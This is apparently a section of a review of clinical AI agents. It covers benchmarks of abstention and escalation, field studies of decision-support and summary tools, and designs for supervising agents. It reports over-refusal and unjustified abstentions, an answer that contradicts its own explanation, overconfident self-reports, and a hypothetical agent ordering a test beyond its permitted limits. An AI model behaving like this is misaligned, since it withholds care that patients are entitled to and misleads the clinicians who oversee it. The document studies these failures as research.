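*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) also found that abstaining too rarely was the larger problem. Human annotators judged which medical questions lacked the information needed to answer them. When the model abstained, the annotators agreed 71% of the time, but it abstained in only 13% of the cases where they thought it should. These percentages are rough because they could come from as few as seven abstentions.

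### EHR-RobustGym: paired questions about hospital records

In those tests, the facts are missing from a short written case. An agent that searches a patient record has a harder job because it must first establish that the fact isn't there. For *EHR-RobustGym*, Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 5,486 pairs of questions on a database of 365,000 patients from one hospital system. The questions in each pair differ in one condition, so only one can be answered.

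In one unanswerable question, the agent has to find the first dose of insulin a patient received after their blood potassium first exceeded 6.0 mmol/L. The record shows 10 units of insulin at 09:00 and the high potassium result at 10:00. An agent that finds both entries but ignores their order answers "10 units". The correct response is that the record contains no such dose.

The wrong answer could do harm. Doctors use insulin to treat dangerously high potassium because it moves potassium from the blood into cells, so a doctor who reads "10 units" may conclude that someone has already treated the patient. The benchmark accepts an empty answer here, but that would not be enough on a ward, where a potassium level above 6.0 with no recorded insulin afterwards is a reason to alert a clinician.

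Other questions are unanswerable because the record lacks an entry, or because the entry exists but its value is missing or contradicts the question. To pass, the agent must return an empty answer, and its searches must have produced evidence that the record doesn't support an answer. Another model, GPT-5.2, checks that evidence. The table shows the results for the seven proprietary and large open models. The last column shows the results with one sentence added to the prompt, an instruction to check carefully that the record supports the requested information.

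| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Unanswerable, with instruction to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% | 55.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.7% | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Average | 62.2% | 37.9% | 40.1% |

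Half of the questions are about groups of patients, and some of those are unanswerable only because the benchmark forbids reporting on groups smaller than five, a rule that has little to do with bedside decisions. But the fall is at least as large on questions about a single patient, where the seven models averaged 76.8% on answerable questions and 49.5% on unanswerable ones.

GPT-5.4 had the most trouble when every entry existed but the entries did not fit together, as in the insulin example. It passed 43.2% of those questions, compared with 58.3% when an entry was absent. Another question was about a patient's potassium during their first hospital stay, but described that stay as including a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, which only the second stay had. GPT-5.4 noted the mismatch in its explanation but gave the potassium from the second stay as its answer. A doctor who read the explanation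 could notice the substitution, but software that copied only the answer would store a value from the wrong stay.

### Why refusing more is not safer

GPT-4.1 returned an empty answer to 80.6% of the unanswerable questions, but its searches justified only 35.3% of those answers. The rest were correct only by chance, because it had not established that the information was missing. It also answered only 37.7% of the answerable questions correctly. A doctor would therefore learn little about the patient from one of its empty answers.

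Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 successful runs chosen in three ways.

| Training runs | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only answerable questions | 35.4% | 1.1% |
| Only unanswerable questions | 0.0% | 51.8% |
| Half of each | 30.1% | 29.4% |

If a hospital tested only whether the agent abstains when it should, the hospital would choose the version that could not answer any of the answerable questions. Needless refusals can also harm patients by delaying treatment or leading to unnecessary tests.

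### Instructions compared with training

The instruction to check the evidence raised the average score on unanswerable questions by only about two points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained six points, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 each lost half a point. Five smaller models' scores barely changed, since most of these models could hardly do the task.

Training helped the smaller models far more. They first learned to imitate successful runs by stronger models, then practiced on further questions with reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct answers and justified abstentions. Qwen3-14B rose from 12.1% to 70.4% on answerable questions and from 5.9% to 62.6% on unanswerable ones, slightly above the untrained Gemini 3.1 Pro. Llama-3.1-8B started near zero and reached 49.1% and 39.7%. Much of this improvement must come from learning to use the database, because before training both models failed the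 vast majority of answerable questions too.

Qwen3-14B did equally well on types of question the researchers had left out of its training, so it had learned more than a few templates. However, all these questions came from the same hospital system. Training can also damage other abilities. After training, the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 78.9% to 33.7% on a set of school mathematics problems.

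### The escalation benchmark

EHR-RobustGym gives an agent no way to hand over a case. In a benchmark from October 2026, Zheng and colleagues test handovers directly with 400 synthetic episodes, such as a patient's message or a call to a nurse. They wrote 40 scenarios by hand and produced two wordings of each. Every wording has five variants: complete information, a missing key fact, an outdated summary, a contradiction, and a warning sign that arrives after the request.

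They tested five small open models on 320 of the episodes, 100 of which required escalation. One set of instructions only described the four actions. Another told the model to look for missing, outdated and conflicting information, and stated that failing to escalate when required is worse than escalating needlessly.

| Model | Escalations missed, plain instructions | Escalations missed, instructions to heed uncertainty | Escalations missed, rule-based controller added | Needless escalations with controller |
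|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98% | 97% | 16% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90% | 90% | 16% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 36% | 48% | 12% | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 46% | 16% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 32% | 24% | 7% |

Qwen3-1.7B chose an acceptable action in 91% of episodes with complete information, but it also answered 91% of the episodes it should have escalated. The first figure is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. The model apparently answered almost everything, and answering is usually right when the information is complete.

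Other models named the danger but chose too weak a response. In one episode, someone requests extra potassium for a patient whose morning result was low, at 3.1 mmol/L. A newer result is 5.9, flagged as possibly raised by damaged blood cells in the sample. If the 5.9 is real, more potassium could be dangerous. Gemma-3-4B identified this risk in its written reason but abstained instead of escalating. In the levothyroxine case, it named the thyroid symptoms but asked a question instead of escalating. The instructions to heed uncertainty made this problem worse for Gemma by moving it from escalating to asking.

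### The 5:1 cost rule

An agent could avoid every missed escalation by escalating everything, so the benchmark also counts the cost of needless ones. Its score follows a formula that Yao and colleagues proposed in their work on evaluating workflows:

U = (TP + TN − 5·FN − FP) / N

TP is the number of correct escalations, TN the number of cases the agent rightly did not escalate, FN the number of missed escalations, FP the number of needless ones, and N the total number of cases. With the instructions to heed uncertainty, Qwen3.5-9B escalated 68 of the 100 cases that required it, missed 32 and needlessly escalated four others, so its score is (68 + 216 − 160 − 4) / 320 = 0.375.

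Qwen3-1.7B scored −0.819 and Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.688, both worse than the −0.375 that an agent would score by escalating every case. An agent that never escalated would score −0.875.

Under this rule, an agent should escalate whenever the probability p that a case needs escalation is above 25%. Escalating scores p − (1 − p) points on average and not escalating scores (1 − p) − 5p, so the two are equal at p = 0.25. If a missed escalation lost 10 points instead of five, the threshold would fall to about 15%.

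Zheng and colleagues say that neither ratio estimates actual harm or staffing costs. A missed heart attack also counts the same as a missed rash. Yao and colleagues want the clinicians who govern a task to review the costs before anyone runs the test.

### Why stated confidence did not help

To use such a threshold, an agent needs a reliable estimate of its own uncertainty. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model, so the benchmark required a confidence between 0 and 1 with every decision. Confidence is well calibrated if decisions with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time.

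Expected calibration error measures how far a model departs from this. The researchers sort decisions into ten groups by stated confidence and calculate:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of decisions in group b, acc_b is the share that were right, and conf_b is their average stated confidence. The five models had errors between 0.10 and 0.54. Their average confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions.

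An overconfident model could still be useful if it were less confident when wrong. AUROC, a standard measure of this, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong decision has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.77. The researchers also looked for a rule that used confidence alone to decide when to escalate, but the best one they found on practice cases changed none of the models' decisions.

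Part of the problem is that the confidence score refers to the model's decision, but the hospital needs to know how likely it is that the patient is in danger. In the potassium case, Gemma-3-4B's score of 0.95 was its confidence in abstaining.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested escalation outside medicine, on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. Whether a model overestimated or underestimated its accuracy varied with the model and the task. A hospital that changes the model or gives the agent a new task therefore can't assume that its confidence threshold will still work.

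### A rule-based controller and its weakness

Zheng and colleagues had more success with a simple program that checks the text of each episode after the model has chosen an action. It calculates a risk score:

R = w_u(1 − conf) + w_c·C + w_m·M + w_h·H

C is 1 if the text contains a phrase that suggests a contradiction, M is 1 if it contains a phrase that suggests missing information, and H is 1 if it contains a warning symptom. Each is otherwise 0. The weights w determine how much each counts. If R is above a high threshold, the program escalates the case. If R is between a low threshold and the high one and the model chose to answer, the program makes it ask a question instead.

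With this controller, the five models missed 12% to 24% of required escalations. Stated confidence had no consistent effect, and Qwen3.5-9B scored higher without it (0.55 compared with 0.45).

The controller depends on exact phrases. In a separate test, its detectors recognized all 30 phrases that the researchers had built them around but none of 30 rewordings. For example, they caught "shortness of breath" but missed "dyspnea", the medical term for it, which clinicians write every day. The researchers chose rewordings that avoided the known phrases, so this result doesn't show how often the detectors would fail on real messages. Software that compares meanings instead of exact words recognized nine of the ten reworded warning signs but only three of the ten reworded signs of missing information.

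The benchmark has other limits. One author decided the correct action for each episode, and no clinician reviewed the decisions, although the protocol by Yao and colleagues calls for two qualified annotators and a third reviewer to settle disagreements. The 320 test episodes come from only 32 scenarios. For 62 of the 400 episodes, more than one action is acceptable, and when the researchers left these out, the controller no longer improved Qwen3.5-9B's score. The largest model has 9.7 billion parameters, so the rates of missed escalation do not apply to frontier models.

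### Tests of frontier models

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon Health AI, is the closest test of stronger models. Ten models each handled 1,200 conversations with simulated patients, using tools to book appointments, request refills or message a doctor. Their standing instructions included escalating urgent situations. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 graded every conversation on a five-point scale, with 3 as the pass mark.

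| Model | Passed on clinical safety | Passed on triage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 56% | 32% |

Triage here means asking about symptoms, judging how serious they are and recommending the right level of care. Agents often failed by carrying out an administrative request, such as a booking, without first finding out whether the patient needed urgent help. The four strongest models rarely failed the safety grade, which covers missed emergencies. When they did, it was mostly because they recognized suicidal thoughts but did not give a crisis line number.

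These results suggest that frontier models miss far fewer emergencies than the small models above, but the two benchmarks measure different things. The triage pass rate doesn't measure how often a model escalates correctly, and conversations with little to triage receive a 4 by default, which raises the pass rates. The two models that graded the conversations also ranked highest overall. In the 75 conversations that clinicians checked, their grades were within one point of the grading models' scores 79% to 93% of the time, but one point can separate a pass from a fail. The agents served patients, so the results may not apply to an agent that reports to a doctor.

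### The cost of needless alerts

Needless escalations take clinicians' time, and staff who see many of them may dismiss the real ones, a problem called alert fatigue. With the controller, Zheng and colleagues counted 16 to 38 needless escalations among 220 cases, although escalation was an acceptable choice in six to ten of them. Some came from notes that mentioned past suicidal thoughts or stated that a patient had none. Another occurred because the program searched for arm numbness and found "arm" and "numb" inside "pharmacy, lot number".

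Models can be overcautious without such a program. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with physicians on decisions such as whether a patient could manage at home. Several models recommended self-care much less often than the physicians did, which would send more people to appointments they don't need. Qwen2.5-32B caused less of this extra work than several others, but did substantially more harm when the researchers changed how the cases were presented.

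The burden also depends on how common real emergencies are. In the escalation benchmark, 31% of test cases required escalation. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages a day, only 20 of them require escalation, and the error rates for Qwen3.5-9B stay the same.

| | Without controller | With controller |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages escalated | 14 | 15 |
| Urgent messages missed | 6 | 5 |
| Needless escalations | 18 | 71 |
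| Score under the 5:1 rule | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The controller raised this model's benchmark score from 0.375 to 0.45, but would lower its score in the clinic. Each day, it would catch one or two more urgent messages but add about 53 needless alerts. If a nurse spent three minutes on each needless alert, they would take more than two and a half hours in total. A clinic should therefore count how many of its messages are urgent before setting a threshold for escalation.

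## What happens when clinicians use these systems?

A correct alert helps a patient only if a clinician reads and acts on it. Benchmarks leave the clinician out, so they can't measure how often that happens. Researchers have begun to test language-model systems with clinicians and real patients, but the systems in the main studies had only parts of an agent's loop. AI Consult, in Kenya, runs a model once each time a clinician completes part of a note. MedAgentBrief, at Stanford, runs a model several times in a fixed order. AMIE, which Google and a Boston hospital tested in a clinic, chooses which questions to ask. None of the three chose its own searches of the patient record or placed an order in these studies.

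### AI Consult: a single check at each stage of a visit

AI Consult implements less of the loop of planning, action, reflection and memory than the other systems do. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its record system to check clinicians' decisions in the background. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who treat patients on their own after three years of training and a one-year internship.

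When the clinician moves on from a field such as the diagnosis or medications, the software sends what they have written so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow rings a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still keep their original decision. The model has no tools and runs only when the software calls it. Only the clinician can correct the decision, and the software runs the check again after any change.

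Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back.

In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the results for the main study period. Its last two columns are calculated from the first two.

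| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error | Implied error rate without the tool | Implied error rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 27.8 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 | 57% | 49% |

These are large benefits for a simple tool, but the physicians graded the visits from notes, without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing details, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Graders who judged the same visit also agreed little on whether it contained a treatment error, scoring only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis.

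The software alone did not produce these reductions. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. Clinicians who saw the red warnings initially left them unresolved about as often as colleagues whose warnings the software recorded but hid. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed each one how they ranked against their peers. Their share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group whose warnings were hidden. A clinic that installs the same software without the coaching may get much less from it.

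### The randomized trial in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures within 14 days.

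Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjusted and raw results point in opposite directions because clinics contributed patients to the two groups in different proportions. One clinic supplied 585 patients to the comparison group and only 90 to the AI group. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest.

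The notes improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the clinician had AI Consult. But the trial found no clear difference in several specific practices, including correct antibiotic use for fever and treatment of newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Although some of these comparisons involved few patients, they add to the suspicion that the tool improves notes more than it improves care.

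The trial might also have missed a real benefit. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, and the trial added no incentives to follow the advice. An earlier version of AI Consult had been available since 2024, so some clinicians in the comparison group may have learned from it. The two-week follow-up was also short. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer, Njeri, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her recognize a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Without the referral, the child might have seemed well for the next 14 days and counted as a success.

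The tool cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. The four cents does not include building the software or training the staff.

### MedAgentBrief: several steps in a fixed order

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes how MedAgentBrief drafts the part of a discharge summary that covers a patient's stay in hospital. A model first writes a draft from the admission note and the latest progress note. It then works through the remaining notes in date order, adding important information and tagging each statement with its source. Finally, it looks for claims that the notes don't support, which is a form of reflection. Stanford calls MedAgentBrief an agent, but it is closer to a fixed workflow because its developers chose the steps in advance.

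Eleven physicians on a 24-bed Stanford unit used software that drafts discharge summaries with Gemini 2.5 Pro for 10 weeks from August 2025. The software emailed each physician new drafts every day, 1,274 in total, covering 384 discharges. The physicians used AI text in 57% of the final summaries. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) and TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describe the results, which appeared in JAMA Network Open in May 2026.

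They gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented facts in two. They thought 88 had no potential for harm if left unedited, 11 had some potential for mild harm and one was likely to cause moderate harm. (Stanford's account gives 21 for mild harm, but the ratings would then add up to 110.) The draft rated most serious said a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the treatment was complete and that the oral drug was to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Two independent reviewers later judged the draft to pose no risk.

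The physicians chose which drafts to comment on. They gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't. If they rejected the worst drafts without comment, the true error rates are higher than the reported ones.

### Perceived and measured time savings

More than 65% of the physicians thought MedAgentBrief saved them time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved more than 15 minutes per summary. The record system's logs showed much smaller savings. Of the seven physicians with earlier data for comparison, five spent less time on summaries during the pilot and two spent more. The largest saving was 2.9 minutes per summary, which was not statistically significant. That physician's time fell from 10.7 minutes to 7.8, so the whole summary had taken less than 15 minutes even before the pilot.

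The logs may miss some of the benefit because they measure only time spent in the discharge summary, and a physician may also spend time reading old notes before writing. April Liang, a Stanford physician and co-author, estimates that a summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes. The researchers' explanation is that correcting a draft feels like less effort than writing one.

Burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, which supports that explanation. But only ten physicians answered both surveys. Two of the ten reported more burnout afterwards, and three reported a higher mental workload. The study had no comparison group, so a quieter season or enthusiasm for a new tool could account for some of the improvement. A hospital that wants to see more patients should plan with the measured times, because a physician can feel less tired without having gained an extra 15 minutes.

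### AMIE: choosing its own questions with real patients

AMIE comes closest to an agent. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), it interviewed 100 adults by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. It kept a running list of likely diagnoses and missing information and used it to choose its next question. The patient's doctor received the conversation and a summary that included possible diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a treatment plan, but the researchers showed it to neither the patient nor the doctor. The study therefore tested AMIE's interviews in live care but not the planning it had previously done with actors.

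A physician watched every chat by video call and could interrupt if, for instance, the patient was in danger or distress. No physician had to interrupt, but this doesn't show that the chats were free of errors, because the same physician spoke to the patient straight afterwards and corrected any mistakes or invented facts. A clinic reproducing these conditions would need a physician for every conversation, which would use up much of the time AMIE might save.

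Eight weeks later, the researchers took each patient's final diagnosis from the chart. AMIE had listed it in 90% of cases and ranked it in the top three in 75%. Evaluators who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated AMIE and the doctors about equally on diagnosis and treatment safety. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. In the earlier tests with actors, AMIE had done especially well on precision and agreement with guidelines, which don't require knowing what a particular clinic can easily arrange.

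The comparison was not independent, because the doctors could read AMIE's suggestions before reaching their own diagnoses. This could have improved the doctors' lists, but it could also have made AMIE look more accurate, since a doctor may have written a diagnosis in the chart partly because AMIE suggested it. The doctors also had advantages, such as being able to examine patients who came in person.

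The patients were also easier cases than those in an ordinary clinic. They had a single complaint, spoke English, owned a computer and did not need emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health problems.

A randomized trial could answer some of these questions. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a trial with the US provider Included Health that will compare conversational AI with standard practice. Google has since reported the trial's launch, but no results. Elsewhere, it still describes AMIE as a research system.

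There is still little evidence on agents that combine planning, action, reflection and memory, and few of those that Njei and colleagues reviewed had reached a clinical pilot. An agent that searches the record, plans tests and prepares orders also gives the clinician much more to check than AI Consult's short warnings do, so good results with simpler tools may not apply to these agents.

### Do clinicians notice wrong advice?

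Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss good advice. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and how clinicians responded, which provides rare evidence of both mistakes in live care. The table combines the counts in the trial's flow diagram.

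| Experts' rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate (918) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral (40) | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Clinicians rejected bad advice more often than good advice, but they still followed 25 of the 42 bad suggestions at least in part. They followed bad advice in full about as often as good advice. These figures are rough because there were only 42 bad suggestions, and clinicians who partly followed one may have taken only the harmless part. An independent review linked none of the trial's serious adverse events to the tool.

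Clinicians ignored 206 good warnings, about eight times the number of bad ones they followed. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, and in 701 of those the clinician had followed the advice only partly or not at all.

This balance depends on how good the advice is. If 300 of 1,000 warnings were bad and the other 700 sound, clinicians behaving as they did in the trial would follow about 179 of the bad warnings and ignore about 157 of the sound ones. Penda's campaign to make clinicians heed the tool made sense because most of the tool's red warnings were sound, but the same campaign for a worse tool could do harm.

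A tool can also mislead when it gives no warning. In the study by Korom and colleagues, physicians found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where AI Consult's final verdict on the diagnosis was green, and treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where its final verdict on the treatment was green. These rates were lower than for yellow or red, but error rates in the choice of tests did not clearly differ by color. A clinician who takes green to mean "correct" would therefore often be wrong. The study does not report whether a green mark made clinicians less careful. Because one group of clinicians at Penda could not see the tool's marks, this could be tested by comparing visits that were green from the start in both groups. If seeing green makes clinicians less careful, those who saw it should have made more errors in these visits than those who didn't.

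Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because nothing on the page looks wrong. The MedAgentBrief study describes the omissions as "identifiable during physician review". But the physicians who used the drafts also reported the omissions, so the study could count only those they noticed. Independent reviewers would have to compare the signed summaries with the full record to estimate how many the physicians missed.

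The benefit and the risk may also fall on the same patients. Liang found the drafts most helpful for complicated patients whom she met shortly before discharge, and one draft drew her attention to a patient's anemia. But a doctor is also least likely to know what a draft has left out about such patients.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from 10 physicians on a similar summary tool. The physicians mostly liked it and reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. In one summary, however, the tool described a patient's moderate heart valve narrowing as "severe". This kind of mistake is easy to miss because both words are plausible, and it could lead to the wrong treatment.

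### Learning from the tool and losing skill

Clinicians who rely on a checker might become worse at working without it. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern but did not measure it.

Korom and colleagues report a related, encouraging result. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the first response to any part of the note was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to put in a note to avoid warnings, without improving their judgement.

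In either case, the clinicians still had the tool, and skill loss would show only when they worked without it. Penda's software can run the check without displaying the result, so Penda could hide the warnings from clinicians who have used the tool for a year. If their notes then produced more hidden red warnings than before they first used the tool, that would be evidence of lost skill. Fewer warnings would suggest that the learning had lasted.

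### Comparing clinicians with and without advice

Clinicians also make errors without AI, so errors made with it don't by themselves show that it does harm. In the Penda study, graders judged that clinicians without AI Consult made treatment errors in more than half of visits.

The comparison can also favor doctors. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) examined 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, reviewers rated the two kinds of summary equally good overall. The model's summaries were more concise but less complete and more likely to contain errors, though the potential for harm was low. A hospital would still need to know how a doctor's own summary compares with an AI draft edited by a doctor.

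A simple formula shows what such a comparison has to measure. Let e₀ be the share of cases in which clinicians err without advice, e_r the share with right advice and e_w the share with wrong advice. If a share w of the advice is wrong, clinicians with the tool err at the rate:

(1 − w)·e_r + w·e_w

If wrong advice causes more errors than right advice, the tool reduces the total when:

w < (e₀ − e_r) / (e_w − e_r)

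Suppose, for illustration, that clinicians err in 20% of cases when they work alone, 10% when they get right advice and 50% when they get wrong advice. The tool then reduces errors if less than a quarter of its advice is wrong. Researchers can detect automation bias by comparing right with wrong advice, but they also need a group that works alone to establish whether clinicians would be better off without the tool.

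Researchers can safely plant wrong advice only in simulated cases. With real patients, they would have to randomize clinicians to work with or without the tool and count serious errors in the final decisions. They would identify those errors from the full record and patient follow-up instead of the clinician's note. For an agent that prepares orders, they would count the wrong orders that clinicians signed and the necessary orders that nobody placed.

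Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths or hospital admissions required more than 100,000 patients. Their own trial enrolled fewer than 10,000 in 12 weeks. At that pace, a large enough trial would take almost two and a half years, and the model would be badly out of date by the end. Penda can replace the model in AI Consult, so a long trial could test the service with successive models, but it would no longer measure the effect of any single one.

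## How should agents be supervised, and who is responsible?

None of the systems in those clinical studies could place an order. Once an agent can place orders, a hospital has to decide which actions the agent may take alone, who checks the others, and who is responsible if a mistake harms a patient.

### Limits by scope, action and risk

Bounded autonomy is a fixed limit on what an agent may do without a human's approval. Dinc and Ardic want hospitals to define this limit by clinical scope (which conditions and patients), permitted actions, and the risk of the decision. In their example, an agent that monitors patients after surgery may retrieve laboratory results and follow trends on its own, but must consult a clinician before adjusting a dose or ordering a scan.

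For apixaban, a hospital could limit the agent to adults with atrial fibrillation and no valve disease, and have it hand all other patients over to a clinician. The table shows one cautious way to set the other limits.

| Action | Main risk | What the agent may do | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read results | The agent misses a result or opens the wrong record | Search this patient's record without asking | Nothing at the time; the software logs each search |
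| Draft an order | A doctor signs a wrong dose without noticing | Save a draft that the pharmacy cannot see | Checks the dose against the latest creatinine |
| Sign an order | The patient takes the wrong dose | Nothing | Signs or rejects the draft |
| Change an existing dose | The change overrides another doctor's unrecorded reason, or leaves two active orders | Propose the change and show the current order | Decides, signs the new order and cancels the old one |

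Dinc and Ardic suggest that hospitals widen such limits gradually, after formal validation. They would also count any breach as a failure, even if the action was medically sound. If the apixaban agent ordered a useful kidney test without permission, the patient might benefit, but the hospital would have learned that its limit doesn't reliably stop the agent.

### Permissions and instructions

A hospital can limit what an agent does through the software's permissions or the model's instructions. Ngo and colleagues write that a tool can be read-only, be restricted to one patient's record, use the hospital's existing login system, log every call, or wait for human approval before it changes anything. These limits apply whatever the model writes, whereas an instruction such as "never sign an order" works only if the model follows it.

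Permissions do not check medical judgement, however, and would not have stopped the faulty apixaban run. Instructions can still help, for example by telling the agent to look for the newest creatinine before it chooses a dose. It is sensible to use permissions for anything the agent must never do, and instructions for how it should do the rest. Ngo and colleagues also note that the potential harm grows with the scope of a tool's permissions, so an agent that drafts doses shouldn't have access to billing or staff email.

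### Approval, later review and monitoring

Approval before every action gives a clinician the most control but takes the most time. If a doctor spent 20 seconds on each of the 27 tool calls in an average PhysicianBench task, the approvals would take nine minutes. Most would be for harmless searches, and a doctor who has approved 25 of those in a row may not read the next request carefully. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that change the record or reach the patient.

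Some services review the agent's work almost as it happens. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth platform Alan. A general practitioner has to rate each reply within 15 minutes, and can edit it or take over the conversation. The number of patients Mo can serve therefore depends on how many doctors are available.

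With later review, a clinician checks a batch of completed actions, which avoids interruptions but lets mistakes take effect before the clinician sees them. If a doctor reviewed apixaban orders once a week, the woman in the example could take 14 tablets of the wrong strength before the review. Reviewing only a sample can also miss mistakes. If one order in 200 is wrong, a random sample of 100 orders has only about a 39% chance of including a wrong one. Later review is better suited to work that staff can easily undo, such as sorting messages.

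Audit logs let staff monitor patterns across many runs. Software can flag an agent that suddenly makes far more tool calls, opens records outside its scope or departs from a guideline without stating a reason. Dinc and Ardic want the log to show which guidelines and patient facts the agent used, which options it rejected, what the clinician approved, and why the clinician departed from any advice. A log helps investigators find out what happened and identify other patients affected by the same problem, but it can't stop a bad order by itself.

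These designs work best together. For apixaban, for example, a doctor could approve each order, a pharmacist could compare a week's signed doses with the dosing rule, and the hospital could keep the logs for investigations.

### Google's study of physician oversight

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that could not give patients individual advice until a physician had reviewed it. The system, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, interviewed each patient by text chat, then wrote a clinical note and a draft message with the likely diagnosis and next steps. A physician could edit both before sending the message, or ask for a follow-up consultation instead. The physician did not have to be present during the chat, unlike in AMIE's later study with real patients.

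The researchers told the model not to give advice during the interview, but they did not think this instruction was enough. Worried patients ask what they have, and a model trained to be helpful may tell them. A second agent therefore checked every reply and rewrote any that contained advice, up to three times. The second agent was also a language model, so it could make mistakes too.

Actors played each of 60 invented cases three times, speaking once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. More experienced physicians reviewed the results without knowing who had conducted the interviews, and other physicians then graded the work.

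| | g-AMIE | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Draft messages accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis, graded by a model | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Cases in which the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

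Graders did not think that g-AMIE had definitely given advice in any interview, but what counts as advice is unclear. On an earlier set of 100 conversations, three raters agreed on 80% of replies. In one of the new interviews, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings, which some clinicians would call advice.

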